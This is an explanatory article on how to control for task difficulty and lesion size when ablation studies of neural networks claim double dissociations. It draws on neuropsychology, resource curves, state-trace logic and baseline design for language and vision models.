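# Controls for task difficulty and lesion size in neural network ablation comparisons

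## What an ablation comparison claims and what it must rule out

In an ablation comparison, researchers disable, or lesion, parts of a trained neural network and measure how far performance falls on two or more tasks. If one lesion ruins arithmetic but spares grammar, and another does the opposite, they often conclude that the network has separate mechanisms for the two. Neuropsychologists have drawn the same kind of conclusion about the brain since the 1950s, and have argued for almost as long about what else could produce the pattern.

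The answer matters to people who compare networks with brains. It also matters to people who want to change one behaviour of a model without affecting others, because editing the components behind one task will disturb any other task that shares them (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*).

### How the experiment runs

A unit is any part of the network that the experimenter can disable separately. Most recent comparisons use large language models, which are stacks of a few dozen layer blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of thousands of neurons that each output a single number. The choice of unit determines how small a lesion can be. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

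Disabling a unit means overwriting its activity, usually with zero, its average, or its value on some other input. It is easy to overwrite the wrong values. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, each layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program that zeroed a slice of the output after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Correcting the error produced importance estimates that were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (a correlation of 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

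The experimenter uses a source task to choose which units to disable. One common method is a localizer, a contrast between two sets of inputs that picks out the units responding more strongly to one of them. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a localizer from brain imaging. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, compared every unit's activity on the two sets with a t-test, and took the top 1% as the model's "language units". Researchers can use the same approach on image networks. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silencing units selective for a category such as faces produced predictable recognition failures.

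A localizer shows what a unit responds to, which need not be what the unit does for the answer. The other common method, an attribution score, estimates the effect on the answer. The direct way to find that effect is to run the network on one input, overwrite a single unit with its value from a second input that has a different correct answer, and see how far the output shifts. Doing this neuron by neuron takes too long, so researchers approximate it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, pair each problem with a near-twin, such as "86 + 15" with "86 + 16", and compute for every neuron at once:

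score = (activity on the twin − activity on the original) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer over the twin's answer changes as that neuron's activity changes. The product is a linear estimate, so a high score is a prediction that an actual ablation has to confirm. Scoring methods also disagree. Li and Subramani applied two of them to the same tasks and measured overlap as the share of all selected heads and MLP blocks that appeared in both selections. The two methods' selections for a single task overlapped by 0.23, while one of the methods' selections for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the lesion more than changing the task did.

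After choosing the units, the experimenter runs the network on one or more target tasks, first intact and then lesioned. The deficit is the intact score minus the lesioned score. It should be measured on different examples from those used to choose the units, because the units at the top of any ranking are there partly by chance. Huang split 200 examples in half for this reason. Han and colleagues lesioned the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and measured the damage on each of the other 45. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tested task was in the same domain as the task used to choose the neurons, and by 2.5 points when it was not.

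### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, one ablation harms task A clearly more than task B. A double dissociation adds a second ablation, of different units, that harms B more than A.

The logic comes from patients with brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) uses the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955 because he distrusted single dissociations, in which damage impairs one task but not another. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts that Teuber was considering patients with temporal-lobe damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, and he saw that the visual task might just be the more vulnerable of the two.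 *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives a similar example. Many people can walk but not run, which doesn't show that running uses different legs. Running and throwing do use different limbs, since a broken leg stops only running and a broken arm stops only throwing.

Networks are in some ways better suited to this method than patients. Neurologists cannot choose the injuries that accidents and strokes cause, and they have to assume that the damaged brain has not reorganised itself. A network with frozen weights cannot relearn, and the experimenter can make any lesion, undo it and make many others for comparison. Huang's main experiment, including controls, ran in 199 seconds on a desktop processor. Omitting a control is therefore harder to justify in a network study than in a clinical one, at least for small models.

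### Three claims of rising strength

"These units are for arithmetic" can mean three things, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the units matter for arithmetic, and any reliable drop in arithmetic performance after disabling them supports it. But Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the ablation shows only that the units are necessary. It does not show that they are sufficient for the task, or that the experimenter has found all the units involved.

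The next claim is that the ablated units matter more than comparable units. Removing any 1% of a network may do some harm, so the deficit needs a baseline. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.61% on average, while ablating a random 1% reduced it by 1.68%. Just over a fifth of the damage would therefore be expected from removing any 1% of units. The language units identified by AlKhamissi and colleagues also pass this test. Given "The quick brown fox", four of five models still finished the sentence correctly after losing a random 1% of units, but all five produced gibberish after losing their language units.

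*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used localizers for mathematics and for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) on 16 models. Ablating the chosen units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, performance fell most when the ablated units were those least active during the localizer task.

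The strongest of the three claims is that the units matter for this task in particular. Showing that a unit is far more important than its neighbours doesn't establish this, because the unit may be important for every task. Huang found that disabling five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on a word-copying task by 0.412 on average. Random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.029 on average, random sets from the same layers lowered it by 0.051, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind did as much damage as the selected five. But disabling the selected heads also harmed arithmetic. How much more it harmed copying than arithmetic was only weakly distinguishable from the result for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to beforehand (p = 0.274). Li and Subramani found the same pattern across five models.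 Disabling the heads and MLP blocks they selected mostly did more damage than disabling random controls, yet with one scoring method, a task lost only 0.7 points more when its own selection was disabled than when other tasks' selections were. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

A dissociation is a claim of this third kind, and two careful groups can reach opposite conclusions about it. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units cannot do *any* task posed in words. Han and colleagues report that disabling their language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks outside language by less than half a point. The two lesions were very different. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by what they respond to and disabled up to 1% of them, in the outputs of whole blocks. Han and colleagues chose MLP neurons by their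 estimated effect and disabled 0.1% of them in their main analysis.

### Rival explanations

Take an invented example. A network answers four-choice arithmetic questions with 58% accuracy and two-choice grammar questions with 95%. An experimenter chooses a set of units for each task, zeroes each set in turn, and obtains these deficits, in percentage points:

| Units disabled | Arithmetic | Grammar |
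|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen for arithmetic | 28 | 5 |
| Chosen for grammar | 33 | 41 |

The rows show a double dissociation. Removing the arithmetic units harms arithmetic more than grammar, and removing the grammar units harms grammar more than arithmetic. But the first column suggests a problem, because removing the grammar units harms arithmetic more than removing the arithmetic units does. Jamaa and colleagues found real cases of this pattern. On all three of their theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units.

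Arithmetic may just be more fragile than grammar, in which case any mild disturbance would produce the first row. This would be a resource artefact, in which two tasks need different amounts of one shared resource. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* lists unequal sensitivity of the two tasks among the confounds in magnetic brain stimulation studies. The second row, where grammar falls further, doesn't rule this out. Guessing scores 25% on four-choice questions, so arithmetic had only 33 points to lose and lost them all, while grammar had 45 to lose. Mild damage to a single shared resource could therefore produce the first row, and severe damage to the same resource could produce the second. The control is to match the tasks for difficulty, so that they start from similar scores, have similar room to fall, and decline at a similar rate under damage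 that targets neither.

That explanation requires the grammar lesion to be the heavier one, which is itself a rival explanation. The grammar set may contain more units, or units that every task depends on. Teuber, following the physiologist Karl Lashley, suspected that any large enough lesion of the cortex has a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that may depend on its size. In one model, Li and Subramani found 17 components that were selected for all six of their tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, which make up only about 4% of the heads and blocks in that model. Ablating random units shows how much harm an arbitrary lesion does, and matching them to the targeted units in number, layer and type removes the cruder differences. If the targeted units may be vital to every task, the experimenter can also compare against a lesion that causes the same overall loss,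 whatever its size.

Setting the units to zero may itself have caused the harm. Hanna and colleagues warn that a unit's activity is seldom zero normally, so zeroing it can push the rest of the network into states that never occurred in training. Performance then drops even if the unit contributed nothing to the task. If the grammar units normally sit far from zero and the arithmetic units close to it, the second row of the table will be larger for that reason alone. Repeating the experiment with other replacement values tests this. Han and colleagues substituted values from the alternative input, then averages, then zeros, and got similar results each time.

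Finally, the pattern may hold at only one lesion size. Lashley reported that rats could no longer run a complex maze they had learned after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage lay, but could still run a simpler one after losing as much as 50%. An experimenter who made only 30% lesions would have found a clear single dissociation between the two mazes, even though neither depended on a special region. With only 10% lesions, the experimenter would have found no dissociation. Researchers can check for this by varying the amount removed and reporting the results at every size. AlKhamissi and colleagues did so for their language units, at four sizes from 0.125% to 1%.

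After ruling out these four rival explanations, the experimenter still has to test whether each lesion harms its own source task more than would be expected from chance and general damage, a test that Huang's heads did not pass.

Passing that test as well would support the third claim, but it would not show what the separate parts are. Chater and Ganis demonstrated this with a small electronic circuit that has two modes, one that repeats each incoming letter and one that holds a letter and keeps producing it. The circuit is a flip-flop, the one-bit memory cell of a digital computer. To the extent that it has two parts, one lets the input through and the other stores it, and both modes use both parts. Chater and Ganis broke its wires and logic gates one at a time. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. The obvious but mistaken reading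 of these results is that the circuit has one module for repeating and another for holding. Davies accepts that a double dissociation cannot prove separate modules, and defends it as ordinary scientific evidence, an inference to the best available explanation. On that view, its worth depends on how many of the other explanations the experimenter has eliminated.

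## Matching the difficulty of the tasks

If one task is more sensitive to damage than another, a lesion can produce a misleading single dissociation, so experimenters usually try to compare tasks on which the intact network does equally well. This is only a partial control, because two tasks with the same intact score can respond very differently to the same damage.

### Performance-resource curves

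Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow suggested in 1975 that mental processes compete for limited resources, such as processing effort, memory capacity and channels of communication. *Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) describes their idealised graph of performance against resources. With very little of the resource, a person cannot do the task. Past a minimum, performance jumps to a basic level and then climbs, sometimes with pauses, until more of the resource brings no gain. The task is resource-limited up to that point and data-limited beyond it, where the quality of the input limits performance. For example, nobody can read a number plate in a sufficiently blurred photograph, however hard they try.

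The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice applied such curves to brain damage in 1988. In Davies's account, the argument assumes that damage to a component reduces the resource available, and that a smaller resource never improves performance on any task. The curve for a task may therefore be flat in places, but it never falls as the resource grows. A resource artefact is a pattern of deficits that differences between the tasks' curves can explain, even though the same system performs all the tasks. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which does not show that the brain has a separate system for reading rare words.

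In a network, the resource might be the number of working units in a layer, or the strength of a signal relative to the noise that an ablation adds. The argument holds for any single quantity, provided that every lesion lowers it and performance on every task improves with more of it.

Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, and let r be the fraction that remains after a lesion, from 1 (all) to 0 (none). On the easy task, E, the network scores min(1, r/0.5), so it needs only half the resource for a perfect score. On the hard task, H, it scores r.

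| Share of resource left (r) | Score on E | Score on H | Difference in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 20 |

H and E look perfectly matched if an experimenter tests only the intact network, where accuracy on both is 100%. The intact network has twice as much of the resource as E requires, but accuracy can't measure this reserve because it can't exceed 100%. After a lesion that leaves 60% of the resource, accuracy falls by 40 points on H and stays the same on E. This is a clean single dissociation, even though both tasks depend on the same resource.

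Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, give a more exact account of why task difficulty is hard to match. They write performance as P = f(S, R), where S stands for the features of the task and of the performer, and R for the resources invested. Demand is the amount of resource needed to reach a given level of performance, D = d(S, P), so it depends on the level of performance as well as the task. A perfect score demands 0.5 of the resource on E and all of it on H. If a third task demanded as much as H for a perfect score but a different amount for every lower score, the two would be equally difficult only at a perfect score.

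### What one resource can and cannot produce

A double dissociation looks like a way out, since a fragile task should fall further after *every* lesion. But that holds only if one task is the more fragile at all levels of damage. Give the two tasks new curves, so that E resists moderate damage and then collapses, while H falls early and then levels off. H might be a test in which some questions need careful work, and the network can answer the rest from surface cues that survive almost anything. A mild lesion and a severe lesion of the same resource could then produce these scores:

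| Lesion | Score on E | Score on H |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 100% | 70% |
| Severe | 40% | 60% |

The mild lesion lowers the score on H by 30 points and does not affect E, while the severe lesion lowers E by 60 points and H by only 40. By the usual definition this is a double dissociation, even though the lesions differ only in severity. Davies credits the demonstration to Shallice, who used one task on which performance declined steadily and another on which it stayed level and then dropped.

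Reading down the columns shows that the pattern is fake. The severe lesion leaves the network worse than the mild one on both tasks, as it must if both tasks depend on one shared resource. To prove this, let f and g be the curves for tasks A and B, neither of which falls as the resource grows. Lesion 1 leaves an amount r₁ of the resource and lesion 2 leaves r₂.

- Suppose that A is better after lesion 1, so f(r₁) > f(r₂). Then r₁ must be greater than r₂, because an equal or smaller amount could not give a higher score.
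- Suppose that B is worse after lesion 1, so g(r₁) < g(r₂). Then, for the same reason, r₁ must be smaller than r₂.

If lesion 1 leaves performance better on task A and worse on task B than lesion 2 does, the two lesions did not simply remove different amounts of one resource, because lesion 1 would have had to remove both less and more of it than lesion 2. Davies calls this pattern a double dissociation with cross-over. Chater and Ganis note that running and walking do not show it, because presumably nobody can run but not walk.

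The proof does not require the tasks to be equally difficult. It compares scores on the same task after two different lesions, so the tasks can differ in intact accuracy, number of answer choices and even unit of measurement. Rescaling either task's scores does not affect the result as long as their order is preserved. An experimenter who finds a reliable crossover can therefore rule out the resource artefact without matching the tasks. The invented arithmetic and grammar lesions described earlier do not show a crossover, because the grammar lesion impaired both tasks more than the arithmetic lesion did.

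A crossover is reliable only if both differences between the lesions exceed what chance would produce. Clinicians used to infer a dissociation when a patient scored in the normal range on one task and below it on another, without checking whether the difference could be due to chance. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) found that patients with equivalent deficits on the two tasks very often met conventional criteria for a dissociation. The equivalent mistake with a network is to report a significant drop on A and a non-significant drop on B without testing whether the drops differ. Selecting lesions after seeing their results is worse. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, produced apparent double dissociations in a network with only a single mechanism. Among hundreds of random lesions, a few will impair A unusually badly and a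 few will do the same to B, so picking out those few produces a crossover. The experimenter has to choose the two lesions first and then measure their effects on fresh examples.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, made a related argument with weaker assumptions. The proof above assumes that more of the resource never hurts, but some quantities help one task and hurt another. For example, a model's general readiness to answer "yes" will raise its score on a test where most answers are yes and lower it on a test where most are no. If one lesion reduced this readiness and another increased it, they would produce a perfect crossover by changing only one quantity. Dunn and Kirsner therefore asked for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which the two scores move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions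 between another pair.

In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij explain why one process cannot do this. If each score only rises or only falls as the process increases, a graph of one score against the other can't rise in one stretch and fall in another. They add that when all the curves rise together, the case proved above, a single crossed result is enough to rule out a single process.

Ablation experiments usually satisfy the stricter requirement without extra experiments, because the intact network counts as a condition. For example, suppose the network scores 100 on both A and B when intact, 90 on A and 50 on B after lesion 1, and 60 on A and 80 on B after lesion 2. Both lesions lower both scores, but A is lower and B is higher after lesion 2 than after lesion 1. A curve relating A to B therefore can't pass through all three points if it only rises or only falls. The same is true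 for any crossover in which at least one lesion harms both tasks.

A state-trace plot graphs one task's scores against the other's, with a point for every lesion. Most ablation papers could easily add one, since they tend to have the numbers already. The check can be hard to pass. According to Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018), much of the support for two separate processes in human reasoning disappears under realistic assumptions, as does most of the evidence for two systems of category learning.

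A crossover rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't establish that each task has its own module. Davies describes a system with two parts, both of which serve both tasks. To illustrate, suppose m and n are the fractions of the two parts that still work. Task A's score is the smallest of m, 2n and 1, and task B's is the smallest of 2m, n and 1. Halving m cuts A to 50% and leaves B at 100%, while halving n cuts B to 50% and leaves A at 100%. Yet removing either part completely reduces both scores to zero. If each lesion left at least half of the part it hit, the experimenter would see no sign that both tasks depend on both parts.

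A double dissociation can also appear in a system without separate modules. Shallice pointed out that one patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another at 15 but not at 9. Together they form a double dissociation, though nobody supposes that separate modules handle the two positions. Ablating units that respond to different places in the picture would produce the same kind of dissociation in an image network.

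Chater and Ganis object to the idea of a resource that damage depletes. A logic gate with two inputs can behave in sixteen ways, and damage can switch it to any of them. They found that equally severe faults, measured by the share of input-output pairs that stayed correct, had very different effects on their circuit's two tasks. If the same is true of an attention head or a layer, a single number cannot describe how much of the resource is left, and a crossover may show only that the two lesions damaged the network in different ways. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, was less concerned. He listed differences in resource demand among the potential artefacts, but judged that they were not critical, because the evidence from patients agreed with the evidence from healthy people. Researchers have that kind of independent evidence for few of the tasks they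 give to language models.

### Ways of matching the tasks, and their limits

Without a crossover, the experimenter has to argue that the two tasks were about equally fragile. There are several ways to do this, but each leaves some doubt.

The simplest way to match two tasks is by intact accuracy, but tasks E and H show how this fails. Setting both tasks below the ceiling, for example at 80%, is better, because a network that is short of the resource has none in reserve. But a score of 80% doesn't prove that the network is short of the resource. If a fifth of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, the task is data-limited at 80%, and the network may have plenty of the resource to spare.

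Another approach is to keep only the items that the intact network answers correctly, which puts both tasks at exactly 100%. This can create a dissociation by itself. Suppose a network scoring 58% on four-choice arithmetic questions knows 44% of the answers and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, which adds 14 points, so almost one in four of the retained items is a lucky guess. An unchanged network will repeat those guesses, but a small disturbance in effect makes it guess again, and three out of four of the new guesses are wrong. The score on the retained items falls by 18 points, although the lesion has destroyed no arithmetic ability. For two-choice grammar questions with an intact score of 95%, the same calculation gives a drop of less than 3 points. Keeping only the items that the network solves in several different wordings would remove most of the lucky guesses,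 but the remaining items of one task would still be closer to failure than those of the other.

Testing an easy and a hard version of each task gives stronger evidence. Suppose a lesion aimed at arithmetic ruins one-digit sums but spares convoluted grammar questions on which the intact network does worse. Explaining this with a single resource requires assuming that the sums need more of it than the grammar questions, even though the intact network does better on them. That assumption is awkward but possible, because the grammar questions may be hard for an unrelated reason, such as rare words. A harder version can also change the task itself. For example, long multiplication needs intermediate results, while one-digit sums do not.

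Varying task difficulty at least shows how much of a deficit depends on it. *Difficulty matters* (2013) describes patients with damage to the right side of the brain who become less aware of the space on their left when they do a demanding second task, even though the lesion has not changed. The effect of difficulty is also a reason to be careful with any localizer that contrasts hard problems with easy ones, because it selects units by difficulty.

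A third task can help test whether difficulty explains the result. If the arithmetic lesion spares grammar, the experimenter might add logic puzzles that contain no numbers and on which the network scores the same as on arithmetic. If the lesion spares the puzzles too, that would count against difficulty as the explanation, but it would not rule it out, because the experimenter has again matched the tasks only in the undamaged network. If the lesion impairs the puzzles as well as arithmetic, the result is ambiguous, because both tasks may be fragile or both may need the same step-by-step reasoning.

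Rescaling works on the scores and leaves the tasks alone. The experimenter divides each deficit by the room that the task had to fall:

rescaled deficit = (intact score − lesioned score) / (intact score − chance score)

In the invented example, removing the arithmetic units eliminates 85% of the available arithmetic score (28/33) and 11% of the grammar score (5/45). Removing the grammar units eliminates 100% of the arithmetic score (33/33) and 91% of the grammar score (41/45). This second lesion harms grammar more in raw points but arithmetic more after rescaling, so the double dissociation disappears.

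Rescaling can reveal a floor effect, but it doesn't correct for differences in fragility. E and H have the same intact score and the same chance score, so the formula divides both deficits by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Rescaling is also unreliable when the intact score is close to chance. If the intact score is only 5 points above chance, a random drop of 2 points becomes a deficit of 40%.

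Many language-model studies replace accuracy with log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the ceiling. If a lesion lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.60 on a two-choice question, the model still picks the right answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-probability falls by 0.50. Log-probability might therefore show damage to a task like E long before the model gives its first wrong answer.

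The same drop in log-probability may not mean the same thing on two tasks. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.10 to 0.06, on a question the model could barely answer before the lesion, its log-probability drops by about 0.51, the same as for a fall from 0.90 to 0.54. A lesion can also lower the log-probability of the right answer just by spreading some probability over irrelevant words, without affecting the choice between the possible answers. Using the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers avoids this second problem but not the first. Average log-probability is also sensitive to a few items where the right answer gets a very low probability. It can rank two lesions in a different order from accuracy, so a crossover on one measure may be absent on the other, and it is worth reporting both.

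All these methods try to estimate the shape of each task's curve, which appears only under damage. The most direct approach is therefore to disable growing numbers of random units and choose versions of the tasks whose scores fall together. This would have separated E from H immediately, provided that the random lesions depleted the resource the two share. But random damage lowers many quantities together, so two tasks may decline in step under it and still differ in how much they need whatever the targeted lesion removes.

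### Networks trained on faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) investigated why the brain has regions devoted to faces. They found that networks trained to recognise either objects or faces do poorly on the other. A single network trained on both separated into distinct systems for the two without being instructed to. They also trained networks on other visual categories, including food and cars, and found varying degrees of separation.

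In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) studied VGG16, a standard convolutional network, trained to tell apart 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. Each filter in a convolutional layer detects one kind of pattern across the whole image. They ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how much disabling them impaired each task, and labelled the top 20% for faces as face filters and the top 20% for objects as object filters.

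The two tasks were nowhere near equal in difficulty. The intact network identified 92.54% of faces and 52.34% of objects. (The face task had four times as many possible answers, so the number of choices is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.) Disabling each set of filters had these effects on its own task:

| Task and filters disabled | Intact accuracy | Lesioned accuracy | Deficit in points | Deficit as a share of intact accuracy |
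|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces, after losing the face filters | 92.54% | 30.45% | 62.09 | 67.1% |
| Objects, after losing the object filters | 52.34% | 21.19% | 31.15 | 59.5% |

Miao and Dobs print the face deficit as 59.80 points, but 92.54 minus 30.45 is 62.09. This error matters far less here than the choice of scale. In points, the face deficit is twice the object deficit, but as shares of the intact score, the two differ by only about 8 percentage points. Correcting for chance hardly changes these shares, because guessing would score less than 0.25% on either task. The gap in raw points therefore mostly reflects the higher starting score for faces, rather than a heavier dependence of face recognition on its specialised filters.

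In any case, these four accuracies don't establish a dissociation, because they show each lesion's effect on only its own task. To rule out a single shared resource, object accuracy after the face lesion would have to be above 21.19%, and face accuracy after the object lesion above 30.45%. Miao and Dobs give neither figure. They report that earlier lesion tests validated the two populations of filters, and Lado and Dobs (2025), who studied the same kind of network in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, describe the lesion of the face filters as selectively impairing the face task. If so, both accuracies are probably well above these thresholds, and the 40-point gap in intact accuracy is no objection to a dissociation.

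The ranking procedure supports the same conclusion. If all the filters fed one common resource, those that mattered most for faces would also have mattered most for objects, and the two rankings would have been the same apart from noise.

Miao and Dobs also retrained the network after the lesions, either on one task or on both. Even with the face and object filters permanently disabled, it recovered its original accuracy on both tasks. The remaining filters evidently had enough capacity for both, so the 62-point deficit reflects how the frozen network had come to use its filters rather than a shortage of them. One could still defend a resource explanation by arguing that the lesion weakened a signal the later layers relied on, but the simplest version, in which fewer filters means less capacity, does not fit these results.

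Miao and Dobs also use difficulty to explain what happened after retraining. The network depended on its original object filters about as much as before. It returned to its original face filters more fully when it relearned both tasks together than when it relearned faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that the object task is harder to optimise, so reusing the old filters is the fastest way to recover. That may be right, but faces and objects differ in much besides difficulty, and comparing two tasks can't show which difference is responsible. Retraining on an easier set of objects, chosen so that the intact network scores about 92%, would be a more direct test.

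Lado and Dobs examined how face filters are chosen by comparing four common measures with the ranking from lesions. Each measure scores how much more strongly a filter responds to faces than to other things. The strongest correlation was only 0.29 in magnitude. One measure selected up to 20% of individual units as face-selective, while the others selected at most 3%. Two experimenters who both disabled "the face-selective units" could therefore make lesions of very different sizes and read the performance curves at different points.

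Yet when Lado and Dobs trained a simple classifier to identify people from the activity of 96 filters chosen by each measure, all the sets of filters did about equally well. Information about identity might be spread widely through the layer, or the test might have been too easy to separate the sets. The classifier had to distinguish 100 people, whereas the network had learned 1,714, and on a task that needs only part of the information the filters supply, better and worse sets will get the same score.

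## Random-unit and size-matched baselines

Matching the tasks does not control for lesion size. Removing any hundred units from a network does some harm, and the amount depends on where the units are. To find out how much of a deficit comes from the particular units chosen, experimenters remove other sets of the same size and compare the results.

### Building a baseline

The procedure has five steps:

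1. Choose the units with one set of examples, and keep a separate set for testing.
2. Decide which units may appear in the comparison sets, and what those sets must share with the chosen one besides their size.
3. Draw a comparison set at random.
4. Ablate it by the same method as the chosen set, and measure the deficit on the same test examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the comparison sets that do at least as much damage as the chosen one.

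Separate test examples prevent a circular result. Suppose none of a network's 144 attention heads matters for a task, so their measured deficits are just noise. The five heads with the largest deficits will still average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. The average for five random heads will usually lie within half a standard deviation of zero, so the top five would show a larger average deficit than practically every random draw. On fresh examples, their deficits would tend to be no larger than those of any other five heads.

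Studies differ on whether the chosen units may reappear in the comparison sets. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) drew random components from everything outside its top 20. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) selected attention heads sensitive to a problem's content or to its abstract form, and drew random heads from outside both selections. Excluding the top units makes random ablation less damaging, because the random sets then contain only lower-ranked units. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, the five chosen heads account for about half of the summed deficits of all 144 heads, so excluding them would have cut the average for random heads from 0.029 to about 0.015.

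Excluding the selected heads from the random baseline also becomes impossible for large lesions. If two selections of equal size do not overlap, a third set of that size can avoid both only if each selection contains at most a third of the heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* removed up to half of the heads, which exceeds this limit.

### What each kind of baseline holds constant

| Baseline | What it shares with the chosen set | What may still differ |
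|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | Number of units | Layer, type, activity |
| Draw from the same layers | Number of units in each layer | Type, activity |
| Draw matched by type | Number of units of each type | Activity, and usually layer |
| Draw matched by activity or norm | How active the units are, or how much activity the lesion removes | How much later layers rely on the units |
| Lowest-ranked units | Number of units | Almost everything else |

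The simplest random baseline draws units uniformly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) shuffled all the heads of a model five times and removed progressively more heads from the top of each list. The random lesions matched the targeted ones in number of heads but not in layer. Each larger lesion also contained all the smaller ones from the same list, so one important head near the top would have lowered the rest of the curve. Five such curves therefore provide less information than five independent draws at every size.

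An ablated head's layer matters because damage to an early layer affects everything computed after it. Four of the five heads that Huang selected were in the first two layers of GPT-2 small. Ablating other heads in the same layers produced an average deficit of 0.051, over three times the 0.015 estimated for unselected heads in general. Comparing the selected heads with a uniform baseline would have overstated their specific effect, because some of the harm came from their location.

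Matching by layer has the drawback of leaving fewer sets to draw from. Three of the five heads came from the first layer, which has nine others, so only 10,164 sets match the chosen one layer by layer, compared with 481 million possible sets of five heads. If the experimenter has chosen most of the units in a layer, only the few that remain are available for comparison.

Component type matters when the units differ in size. Li and Subramani found that, in one model, most of the components serving every task were MLP blocks. A uniform random draw from that model would contain very few of these blocks, so ablating it would seem harmless compared with ablating a chosen set that contained many.

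Two sets of units matched for size, layer and type can still differ greatly in activity. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer of four image networks by their selectivity for a class of image and by their average activity, then divided each layer into 16 groups of equal size. Removing the group that was both most selective and most active did far more damage than removing its neighbours. In one layer of AlexNet, it pushed the correct answer, "bookcase", down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of possible answers. Removing groups that were selective but less active did much less damage. An experimenter who compared the most damaging group only with random units from its layer would have seen a large difference and might have attributed all of it to selectivity.

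There are several ways to remove this difference:

- **Matching each unit's activity.** *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied 26 features associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. (A feature here is a pattern of activity that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out.) The comparison sets each contained 26 random features that were active about as often and about as strongly.
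- **Matching the total amount removed.** *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) added random features one at a time until their combined contribution had almost the same norm, or length as a vector, as that of the chosen features. The two sets could therefore differ in number.
- **Matching the size of the change.** *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the activity of neurons tied to one language with their average activity on other languages. It then shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts did about 1% as much damage to the language in question, and they harmed the other languages equally (0.013 in both cases).

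The same idea works for interventions that add activity instead of removing it. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed the activity of Qwen 3.5-2B along a direction that separates Chinese from English, and 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese. With a push of the same length in a random direction, 2.7% were Chinese.

Matching can remove part of the effect under study. This happens if the arithmetic units work by being very active on sums and the comparison units are chosen to be equally active on sums. Matching on activity measured on neutral inputs is safer. The units under study may also be so extreme that no other units in the network resemble them, so a study should report how close its matches were. *DV-Lens* (2026) altered chosen columns of a model's weight matrices, compared them with random columns of similar norm, and discarded any comparison in which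 the norms differed by more than 2.5%.

Some experimenters use the lowest-ranked units for comparison, to test whether the ranking has any value. If removing the bottom 1% does more harm than removing the top 1%, as Jamaa and colleagues found on one mathematics benchmark, the ranking has failed. But the opposite result is only weak evidence for the ranking, because the bottom 1% may be nearly silent. If the localizer contrasts two kinds of input, the lowest-ranked units may also be the ones that respond most strongly to the kind not being targeted, in which case removing them is a second targeted lesion rather than a neutral control. A ranking also has only one bottom 1%, so the comparison does not show how much the damage varies from set to set.

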